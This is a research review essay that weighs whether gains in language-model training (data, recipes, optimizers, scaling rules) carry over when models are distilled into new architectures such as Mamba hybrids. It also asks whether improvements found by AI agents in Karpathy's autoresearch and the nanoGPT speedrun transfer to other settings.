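Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a variant of Mamba2. Their method, MOHAWK, has three stages:

1. For each layer, write down how much every token draws on every earlier one, and train the Mamba layer to reproduce this table. This took 80 million tokens.
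2. Train each Mamba layer to produce the same output as the attention layer it replaces, using 160 million tokens.
3. Copy the rest of the teacher, including its feed-forward layers, into the student and train the whole student on the teacher's predictions, using 2.76 billion tokens.

The student averaged 62.6 percent on six short language tests, against 64.9 for the teacher. A Mamba2 model of similar size, trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens of other text, averaged 59.6. With the total held at 5 billion tokens, using all three training stages instead of only the last raised the student's score from 54.5 to 62.7 percent.

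As a control, Bick and colleagues used the same procedure and budget to copy Phi-1.5 into another transformer whose attention layers started from scratch. This student scored 64.9 percent, the same as the teacher. The procedure can therefore recover essentially everything these tests measure, so the missing two points probably come from the change of mechanism.

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, copied a transformer's attention weights into Mamba layers and trained the converted model on 20 billion tokens. The original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded from 1 to 10. The converted models scored 7.32 with half of the attention layers kept, 6.74 with a quarter, 6.48 with an eighth and 5.64 with none. In a test on another model, with half the attention layers kept, starting the new layers from the copied weights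 gave a score of 6.69. Starting them from random weights gave 1.04, even though the rest of the network still came from the original model.

Copied attention weights also don't determine how fast the new memory should fade or how strongly each token should change it. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets these controls from statistics of the teacher's attention. Students set up this way reached the same level of recovery with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens than students that only had copied weights.

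### What converted models lose

Short tests can make a conversion look nearly perfect. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted transformers with up to 72 billion parameters into models without ordinary attention, using only 350 to 700 million tokens. They reported that the largest conversion cost under $2,000 and that quality stayed close to the original's. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) later tested the 7-billion-parameter version and several other converted models on harder tasks. Each cell below gives the original model's average score in percent, then the converted model's. In the retrieval test, models must find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

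| Converted model | Design | Common sense and knowledge | Retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B (Goldstein and colleagues) | Recurrent | 73.6 → 71.6 | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
| Llamba-3B | Recurrent | 65.9 → 65.6 | 94.1 → 0.7 | 30.5 → 14.3 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Hybrid | 73.1 → 70.7 | 99.8 → 67.9 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| HypeNet-5B | Hybrid | 68.6 → 64.8 | 99.9 → 58.0 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
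| OPAL-Qwen3 (Raje and colleagues) | Hybrid | 68.6 → 59.6 | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| OPAL-MiMo (Raje and colleagues) | Hybrid | 61.9 → 58.0 | 97.0 → 97.7 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

The first model kept 97 percent of its teacher's score on the short tests but almost none of the teacher's ability to find a fact in a long text. This is partly because of its fixed-size memory, which also limits recurrent models trained from scratch. But the hybrids lost a lot too, which Raje and colleagues attribute to the training. A student trained only on fixed text never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. When it writes a long answer, one wrong token alters its memory, which makes the next mistake more likely. Some students ended up repeating themselves or drifting into unrelated prose.

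Their method, OPAL, adds a stage in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token. The answers start at 512 tokens and grow to 32,000. This stage uses 2 billion of the roughly 3 billion training tokens. In a comparison that gave the stage 400 million tokens, the student solved 33.3 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while students trained instead on existing text or on the teacher's answers solved about 17 percent.

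OPAL's Qwen3 student lost 9 points on the short tests, more than any of the earlier conversions in the table, and solved 40.4 percent of the problems on the 2025 edition of the same competition, against the teacher's 63.7. The student also keeps a quarter of the attention layers, so its perfect score on retrieval doesn't show that a recurrent mechanism has taken over retrieval. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) chooses which attention layers a hybrid should keep by how much each one helps bring the student's predictions close to the teacher's.

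The training procedure can matter more than how much the two architectures differ. Raje and colleagues also converted MiMo, their second teacher, to a compressed form of attention, using 3 billion tokens of ordinary further training. Although the new design was still a form of attention, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 97 percent to 27 percent. The OPAL version, with three-quarters of its attention layers replaced by recurrent ones, scored 93.8 percent. The team ran the rival method itself, and the method's inventors might have achieved a higher score.

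### The cost of a conversion

According to the published figures, Phi-1.5's developers trained it on 150 billion tokens, and converting it to another architecture took 3 billion, or 2 percent as many.

The ratio in compute is a little higher, because the teacher has to run alongside the student. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes two. The original training used about 6 × 1.3 × 150 = 1,170 units, where a unit is a billion billion operations. The student has 1.5 billion parameters, so the conversion used at most about (6 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.3) × 3 = 35 units, or 3 percent of the original. This estimate excludes failed attempts and the work of developing the method.

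Later conversions used a much smaller percentage of their teachers' training tokens, but partly because those teachers were trained on so many. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted Qwen3-8B into a hybrid with just under 150 billion tokens, about 0.4 percent of the 36 trillion used to train the original model but 50 times as many as the Phi conversion used. Raje and colleagues point out that this approaches 160 billion, the amount that would make the best use of compute when training a model of that size from scratch. A model trained from scratch on so little text would almost certainly be much worse than Qwen3-8B, so the conversion still saved a great deal of training. But a developer whose old model was trained on only a few hundred billion tokens would save much less.

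### Inherited content and new training

In these experiments, much of what the teacher had learned stayed in layers that the student reused. In OPAL's Qwen3 student, the new recurrent layers hold 1.14 billion of the 4.55 billion parameters. The other 75 percent or so are in parts taken from the teacher, and even the new layers started from its attention weights. Bick and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers, where researchers think language models store much of their knowledge, and still got good results. A successor with different layer sizes or no feed-forward layers couldn't reuse the old model's weights so easily. It could still be trained on the old model's outputs, but the failure with randomly initialized layers suggests that this would take far more training.

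A student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. On one of the six tests, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, Phi-1.5 scored 53.4 percent and its converted version 50.1, while Mamba models trained from scratch on other text scored about 65. A system presumably changes its architecture to become better, but imitation alone mostly brings the new model up to the level of the old one.

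To go beyond what its teacher knew, the new model needs training methods that work in its own design. Conversion is a poor test of whether the old methods do. Suppose a new optimizer halves the compute needed to train a transformer. A recurrent student can inherit what the transformer learned with it, even if the same optimizer would give no advantage in training the student. Conversely, Bick and colleagues removed a normalization step and other components that had helped Mamba2 when its developers trained it from scratch, and found that the converted model didn't need them.

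One comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues does bear on training methods. Their 32-billion-parameter hybrid, with half its attention layers replaced, beat the original Qwen3-32B by an average of 3.8 points on reasoning tests. When they gave the original transformer the same further training, the two models finished within about 1 percent of each other. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra training rather than the new architecture, and that training apparently helped both designs about equally. This is encouraging for the transfer of training data and recipes, but the hybrid kept half of the transformer's attention layers and most of its weights.

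## How much of past progress was tied to one architecture

A system that gave up the transformer could lose most of the progress language models have made if that progress came mostly from adjustments that suit only the transformer. It would have much less to lose if the progress came from better training text. Tests of single changes don't show how much each kind of change contributed, so researchers have tried to estimate this by fitting curves to the results of published models and by retraining old designs to measure how far they lag behind newer ones.

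### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They fitted one equation to all of them:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The powers of N and D describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential factors lower it further each year even if N and D stay the same. In the first term, a yearly decline at rate a has the same effect as growth in the number of parameters at rate a/α. In the second, a decline at rate b has the same effect as growth in the number of training tokens at rate b/β. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so efficiency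 grows at rate a/α + b/β per year.

By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data.

They also estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term that lowers every transformer's loss by the same proportion. The estimated reduction was 4.6 percent, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of total algorithmic progress. The rest would then have come from other sources, which seems to fit the idea that progress consists of many smaller improvements.

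However, the equation assumes that a given increase in size or data helps every design equally. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times as much compute reduced the part of the loss above its floor by about 19 percent for a modern transformer, but by only 14 percent for an LSTM. If a fit uses 17 percent for both, each larger transformer will beat its predicted loss by slightly more than the last. Because the largest transformers are also the most recent, this surplus will look like the result of new algorithms, even though it comes from the larger scale.

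An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose developers switch to the transformer when it is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM, then invent nothing more and simply train larger models. With the measured exponents, the gain grows like this:

| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10x |
| 52 | 1,000 | 19x |
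| 275 | 10,000 | 36x |
| 1,450 | 100,000 | 69x |

The design is the same from the first row to the last, yet a study that uses the LSTM as its reference would report almost sevenfold progress, while one that uses the first transformer would report none. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers trained on historically growing amounts of compute. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers throughout.

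Byrnes uses this argument to explain away most of the 8-month halving time. A reader of his essay objected that the data include models from different years with similar amounts of compute, which should reveal whether the later ones are better, but added that time and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. A check by Ho and colleagues also suggests that the data can't settle the matter, because variants of their equation in which the exponents changed over time predicted the results of held-out models almost as well as their preferred version. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since written in a review for Epoch AI that almost all existing estimates of this kind were misleading, including his own.

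Another possible error comes from how developers choose their datasets. The estimated rate of progress includes b/β, so an exponent β that is too small makes progress look too fast. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, points out that fits to published models give a β of around 0.04, which looks far too low compared with results from controlled experiments. As a first estimate, this would overstate the rate of progress ninefold, and correcting it would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years. The bias could also make progress look too slow. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fit will attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to the data.

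### Retraining the older designs

Controlled experiments avoid these problems because the researchers choose the algorithm and the amount of compute for each run. Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87x |
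| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of an ordinary activation function | 1.17x |
| RMS normalization instead of layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |

The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. For changes that are hard to test in such small models, the team took estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts layers, up to 3x for better data and about 1.6x for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Even with all of these, the total is about 76x, and the 22,000x estimated from published models is nearly 300 times as large.

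To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the estimated floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above the floor. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the second loss as the first. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 60x figure that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate was 7.2x. The 60x figure comes from an older translation test that Ho and colleagues cite.

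The gains from the other changes stayed nearly constant as compute increased. Reverting four components to their older versions lowered the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Taken literally, this difference would make the combined gain grow by about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 90 percent for the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Switching between AdamW and plain gradient descent also made little difference to the exponent.

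The second improvement whose value depended strongly on scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule under which a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The new rule is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained using it. The formula Gundlach and colleagues derived for the benefit of switching rules gives about 1.2x for a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for 2023. The 3.7x is within the range of 2x to 4x that Ho and colleagues had calculated for the largest models of the time.

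Extending all the results to the 2023 budget gives the following accounting. The shares are on a log scale.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer that follows the Kaplan rule | 352x | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6x | 12% |
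| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from data, tokenizers, many small untested changes, or an error in the exponents.

The exponents could well be wrong, because the team ran the final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed near the smallest training runs in the fit, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The paper's first version, which extended the curves to a somewhat larger budget, gave a total above 20,000x. Epoch AI describes that version's extrapolation, which reached five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, as heroic. The team also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than theirs did. Each change's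 share of the gain is more stable than the total, since the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case the team examined.

The dependence on scale may be even stronger than this accounting suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts layers grows with compute instead of staying at 2x. One estimates 7x at 10²² operations and the other 20x at only 10²⁰, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Forethought also calculates, using figures from the paper's first version, that the improvements made between 2017 and 2025 were worth 21,400x at the budgets developers used, but only 155x for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

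### Five kinds of progress since the transformer

These experiments leave out much of what developers have done since 2018. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts that work into five categories.

Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, such as its architecture and optimizer, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings. He estimates 2x to 3x from mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5x from the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps another 2x from changes they left out, such as Muon.

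Another category of improvements lets models handle long texts. The original transformer could do this in principle, but storing the keys and values took so much memory that the chips would have sat almost idle. In 2019, researchers reduced the memory by having parts of the attention layer share keys and values. This made the model worse, but later versions recovered most of the loss. Byrnes considers such methods very important but doesn't try to quantify them. They are closely tied to attention. A purely recurrent model has no growing store of keys and values to compress, so it can't use these methods and doesn't need them.

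The third category is optimization for a particular set of chips. Byrnes stresses that these savings have a ceiling. He guesses that they might reach a factor of 20 compared with a hurried first version of the code, and perhaps a factor of 3 many months later. The fourth category is better training data, including text written for the purpose by experts or generated by a stronger model. The last covers changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training on human preferences, learning to reason at length, and handling images.

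As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy puts the cost of training it at $73, for three hours on eight chips. He estimates that GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, cost about $43,000. Both score about the same on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the savings might break down like this:

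| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Core learning algorithm | 5x |
| Optimizations for the setup | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

Without the cheaper hardware, a 100x improvement remains, and data account for about 45 percent of it on a log scale. But only the 600x total comes from reported costs. Byrnes chose the individual factors to show that his account could explain the total, and other sets of factors could multiply to 600 just as well. It is at least plausible that data made a large difference on tests of knowledge, since GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text.

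Byrnes also disputes Dario Amodei's much higher guess, made in 2025, that algorithmic improvements were raising efficiency by about 4x a year. Amodei wrote that every leading company often finds gains of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. At 4x a year, seven years of work on transformers would yield about 16,000x, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of their capacity drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The company might record this as a 1.5x improvement in its algorithms, although the added chips already account for all the extra computation.

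Several readers defended Amodei. One pointed out that he had given 4x as the current rate, not the average, and that the number of researchers has grown a great deal. Amodei had cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68x to 4x over seven years, the total would be roughly 800x, far below 16,000x but still much more than Byrnes allows for the core algorithm. Byrnes replied that just three of the very large gains would multiply to 1,000x. In the first version of the essay, Byrnes had estimated the gain from the optimizations at up to 20x. Another reader put it at about 2x, citing large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that had used 30 to 55 percent of their chips' capacity. Byrnes welcomed these figures and revised that part of the essay.

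The same reader thought the experiments had missed most of the field's ideas. Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six changes, while recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine dozens. The reader credited Muon alone with a gain of about 2x, although its measured advantage over a well-tuned AdamW is usually smaller. One of the paper's authors replied that many of these changes came after 2023, the end of the period they were trying to explain. The reader also noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, had needed about a tenth as much compute as two public models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. No published change to the algorithm seemed to explain this, but Byrnes thought the data might, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books.

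Other readers questioned the categories. If a better algorithm writes the training text, it isn't obvious whether the gain belongs under data or algorithms. Fixed categories also provide no way to divide the credit between two improvements that work only together. For example, some practice problems are useful only to a model trained by trial and error.

### The share that came from data

Few researchers have measured the contributions of data and models separately. Patel and Han (2026) did so in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by pairing model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. The recipes, which include architecture, optimizer and training settings, range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest text collection is an open version of GPT-2's training data, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which consists of text that a trained classifier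 selected from a very large web crawl. Patel and Han trained a model from scratch for each combination and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

With 10¹⁹ operations of compute, the newer data raised efficiency 12x and the newer recipes raised it 3.7x. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other. In a grid of all the combinations, adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. This is encouraging for transfer, because better text helped old and new designs alike. But the gains overlap when converted into compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions raised efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total, which is less than the 44x that comes from multiplying the two separate gains.

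The result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may do better with more text even if its average quality is lower. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data. Patel and Han also think the main value of many changes to the model was to prevent larger training runs from failing, which doesn't show up as efficiency at small scale. All of their recipes are for transformers, so the experiment shows transfer between versions of that architecture but doesn't test whether a recurrent model would gain as much from the same text.

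*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress came from data, but suggests this may be changing. Millidge argues that companies mostly scaled up between 2022 and 2024, but that larger architectural changes have since appeared in models from DeepSeek and Google, and the Muon optimizer has begun to replace AdamW.

### Current estimates of the yearly rate

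The published rates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the rate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24x |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer and tuned settings | about 1.3x |
| Patel and Han | Training data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.51x |
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | about 1.6x |
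| Gundlach and colleagues | From LSTMs to the transformers of 2023, at growing compute | about 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012 to 2023, with data quality included | about 3x |
| Amodei | A company's own improvements in 2025 | about 4x |
| Epoch AI | All of training, including data and later fine-tuning | about 10x |

Ho gave the last figure in his review for Epoch AI as a personal best guess, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2x and 50x. He doesn't put much trust in any single estimate because a few unusual models can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and had used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month for a year, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

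Ho also doubts that changes to the model alone could support a rate as high as 10x a year. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs aren't very different. Distillation may be one reason for such high figures. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, but the 3 percent doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Gains that grow with scale may explain some of the rest, though probably not the most recent progress. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily.

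### A few large changes or many small ones

Progress in the core learning algorithm seems to have come mostly from a few large changes rather than many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four refinements to the transformer and found that together these accounted for 1.33x of a total gain of 3,360x, or less than 4 percent on a log scale. Even if Ho's total of 22,000x is right, and the missing 6.5x came entirely from small changes that nobody tested, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for about 72 percent on that scale.

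The 2017 transformer, however, combined attention with feed-forward layers, normalization and other parts, and the 352x figure compares the whole package with a one-layer LSTM. Newer recurrent models drop attention but keep much of the rest. In Allen-Zhu's tests at up to 8 billion parameters, they did about as well as transformers on standard benchmarks, although they were worse at recalling details. Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore seems not to require attention. Gundlach and colleagues did not add the other parts to an LSTM one at a time, which could have shown how much each contributed.

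The 352x measures how much better one design is than another, and a successor would bring an advantage of its own, so a system considering a new architecture would only need to carry over what developers added after 2017. In the same accounting, that is 3.7x from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6x from other changes, or just under 10x in total. The rule is about how to divide compute between model size and data, so the idea should apply to most designs that learn from text, although the best division may differ. Mixture-of-experts layers should in principle work in recurrent models too. If the rule and these layers both carried over completely, only the 1.33x from the refinements would be at risk.

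A new architecture inherits more of the past gains if we also count data and optimizations for a particular setup. In Byrnes's guess for nanochat, software accounts for a factor of 100. Suppose a new architecture keeps all of the data gain, half of the core learning gain on a log scale, and none of the optimizations. It then keeps about 18x and must be about 5.6 times as efficient in itself to break even. If it also keeps all of the core learning gain, it only has to be 2.5 times as efficient. The earlier comparison of improvement types gives some reason to expect data to transfer best, but there is little direct evidence.

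The move from LSTMs to transformers should be the best historical test of how much algorithmic progress carries over to a new architecture, but nobody has measured how much did. Developers abandoned some LSTM practices, including heavy dropout and the usual choice of optimizer, but kept gradient-based training and next-token prediction. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.8 months for the older designs alone, but the confidence interval was so wide that it included no progress at all. Without knowing how much developers had improved LSTMs, we can't say what share of those improvements was lost in the switch.

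All of these studies also depend on what companies publish, and leading developers now often keep even the compute behind their models secret. The many gains of about 1.2x that Amodei describes would be good evidence that progress consists of many details, but outsiders can't check them. Thirty such gains would multiply to about 240x if they were independent. They would be worth about 40x if they overlapped as much as all the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and only about 3.4x if they overlapped as much as the four refinements to the transformer did.

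## Whether improvements found by AI systems carry over

Human researchers found nearly all the improvements discussed so far, but in a self-improvement loop, AI systems would have to find improvements themselves. Today they mostly try many small changes and keep those that raise a score. This method suits progress made up of many small improvements, but it could also select changes that work only in the setup where they were tested.

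### Searching by trial and error

Andrej Karpathy released a simple program of this kind, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An AI agent modifies the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this overnight (Karpathy, 2026). According to Garry's List, the program has three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The agent can freely edit the second, which holds about 630 lines of code for the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The third holds instructions, written by a person, that guide the agent's research.

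In one published log, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, most of which adjusted a number such as a learning rate. One change halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which suits the five-minute time limit because a smaller batch allows more updates. In *nanochat*, the larger project on which Karpathy based autoresearch, raising the batch to 1 million tokens cut the training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The nanochat model was larger and trained on eight chips instead of one, so each choice may have been right in its own setting. Copying the agent's choice into the longer run might have slowed it down.

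A search can also keep changes that do nothing, because scores vary a little by chance. Suppose an agent tries 83 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first has a 1/2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84, or about 4. Luck is unlikely to explain all 15 changes kept in Karpathy's log, but it could explain some.

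Repeating the runs removes luck, but not the part of a gain that is specific to the setting where it was measured. The measured gain from a change can be written as g + s + e, where g is the part that would appear in any design, s is the part that depends on this particular design, scale and test, and e is luck. If the three are independent and follow the same distribution with a mean of zero, each contributes a third of the measured gain on average. A change that looked 6 percent better should then give about 2 percent elsewhere. Even with enough repeated runs to eliminate e, the expected gain elsewhere is only half the measured one. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between searches. Estimating them requires testing the finished changes in another setting.

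### Earlier automated searches

Automated design predates language-model agents. In neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, a program tries many combinations of components. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes these programs as choosing from options that people had defined in advance. One such search produced the Evolved Transformer, which lost its small lead at larger sizes in the tests by Tay and colleagues.

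Researchers at Google found the optimizer Lion with an automated search over short programs. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it was at best modestly faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Lion is a short formula, so another team can copy it and readjust its few settings. A learned optimizer is harder to adapt because it computes updates with a small neural network instead of a formula. Its developers train that network on many other training runs, so its behavior when training a larger or unfamiliar model depends partly on what those runs covered.

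### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy tested whether an agent's discoveries would transfer to a larger model. The agent worked on nanochat for two days, ran 700 experiments on a 12-layer model and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster, according to Fortune (2026). The larger model had 24 layers, and the gains from the individual changes added up, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, which recounts Karpathy's posts.

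This is good evidence that the changes as a group transferred to a moderately larger model. The average gain per change was only a little over half a percent, so some changes could have done nothing, or even slight harm, without anyone noticing. We also can't tell from the 11 percent how much of the original gain carried over, since that would require the same measurement on the smaller model.

Nanochat is unusually favorable for transferring improvements between model sizes. A user chooses only the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rates, weight decay and length of training from that number, so many settings adjust automatically as the model grows. The project also accepts a change only if it works at every depth, which rules out many tricks that depend on size. But all of these models are transformers, and nobody tried the 20 changes in a recurrent model.

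The agent may also have been working on the less productive part of the problem. Shortly before, nanochat had switched to a different training dataset, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 27 percent, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent's 20 changes together cut the time by less than half that percentage. In autoresearch, the agent isn't allowed to edit the data preparation, so it can't find improvements of this kind.

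### Seventy-seven records in one competition

The nanoGPT speedrun, the public competition in which the optimizer Muon first appeared, shows in detail how accumulated changes produce progress. Starting from a small transformer with 124 million parameters, contestants try to reach a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speed-up, or about 4.6 percent per record.

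METR rated each record by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as changing a setting or switching to a better library, account for about 21x of the 31x speed-up. Because speed-ups multiply, this leaves about 1.5x for the deeper ideas, including Muon. One record gained 30 percent mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing fast attention code. The ratings fit the claim that progress is largely a matter of details, but they are partly subjective, since a single author made them with an AI assistant.

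These results fit much less well with the claim that details don't transfer. METR also recorded where each idea came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7x gain, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6x. On a log scale, imports account for about 55 percent of the progress and adaptations for about 32 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from ideas that were developed elsewhere and still worked in the speedrun.

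We can't learn from the record how often such imports fail, because it doesn't include failed attempts. Most of the imported ideas also came from work on transformers, so they moved to new implementations and scales but stayed within the same architecture family. METR warns that tricks specific to small models probably won't help large ones, and gives Muon as an example of an idea that could transfer because its benefit grows with scale. Direct measurements have given conflicting results on how Muon's advantage changes with scale.

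By April 2026, the official history credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a human. One agent adjusted how work was divided between chips and how connections between layers were controlled. Two others sped up low-level code. The fourth changed the learning-rate schedule, added a stage of training on short texts, and discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, and all were imported or adapted, but the same was true of many recent human records. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came first, so the four successes are weak evidence about the agents' ability.

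In a second study in July, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that improving the speedrun by a further 1 percent costs about $2,500 in human labor. At that price, switching to a new design that couldn't use the last 10 percent of the speed-up would lose about $24,000 worth of work. The loss would be smaller if an agent could quickly find replacements for the lost improvements.

### Rebuilding known improvements

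An improvement can move to another system only if someone can implement it there. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the improvements behind past speedrun records. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code behind one record and had to match the next. It could also receive hints as pseudocode (a simplified outline of the code), a plain-language description, or a short imitation of a research paper.

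The benchmark measures the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

recovered share = (t₁ − t′)/(t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the time of the old record, t₂ is the time of the new one, and t′ is the agent's time. If humans cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it recovers half of the improvement.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. The best one, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40 percent with pseudocode and 46 percent with all three hints. More information didn't always help. Agents did slightly worse on the record that depended on FlexAttention when the researchers gave them documentation for it. Some hints led another model, DeepSeek-R1, to write programs slower than the one it started with.

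The agents had much more trouble when they had to build on their own earlier work. Starting from the original program, o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up. When it had to add the second improvement to its own code, it recovered only about 20 percent, compared with about 60 percent when it started from the human version. On the third improvement, it recovered nothing. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because an agent whose program is already slower than the human record has to make up that difference before it gets any credit. Still, the result suggests that a list of improvements written for one program may be hard to apply to another that has developed differently.

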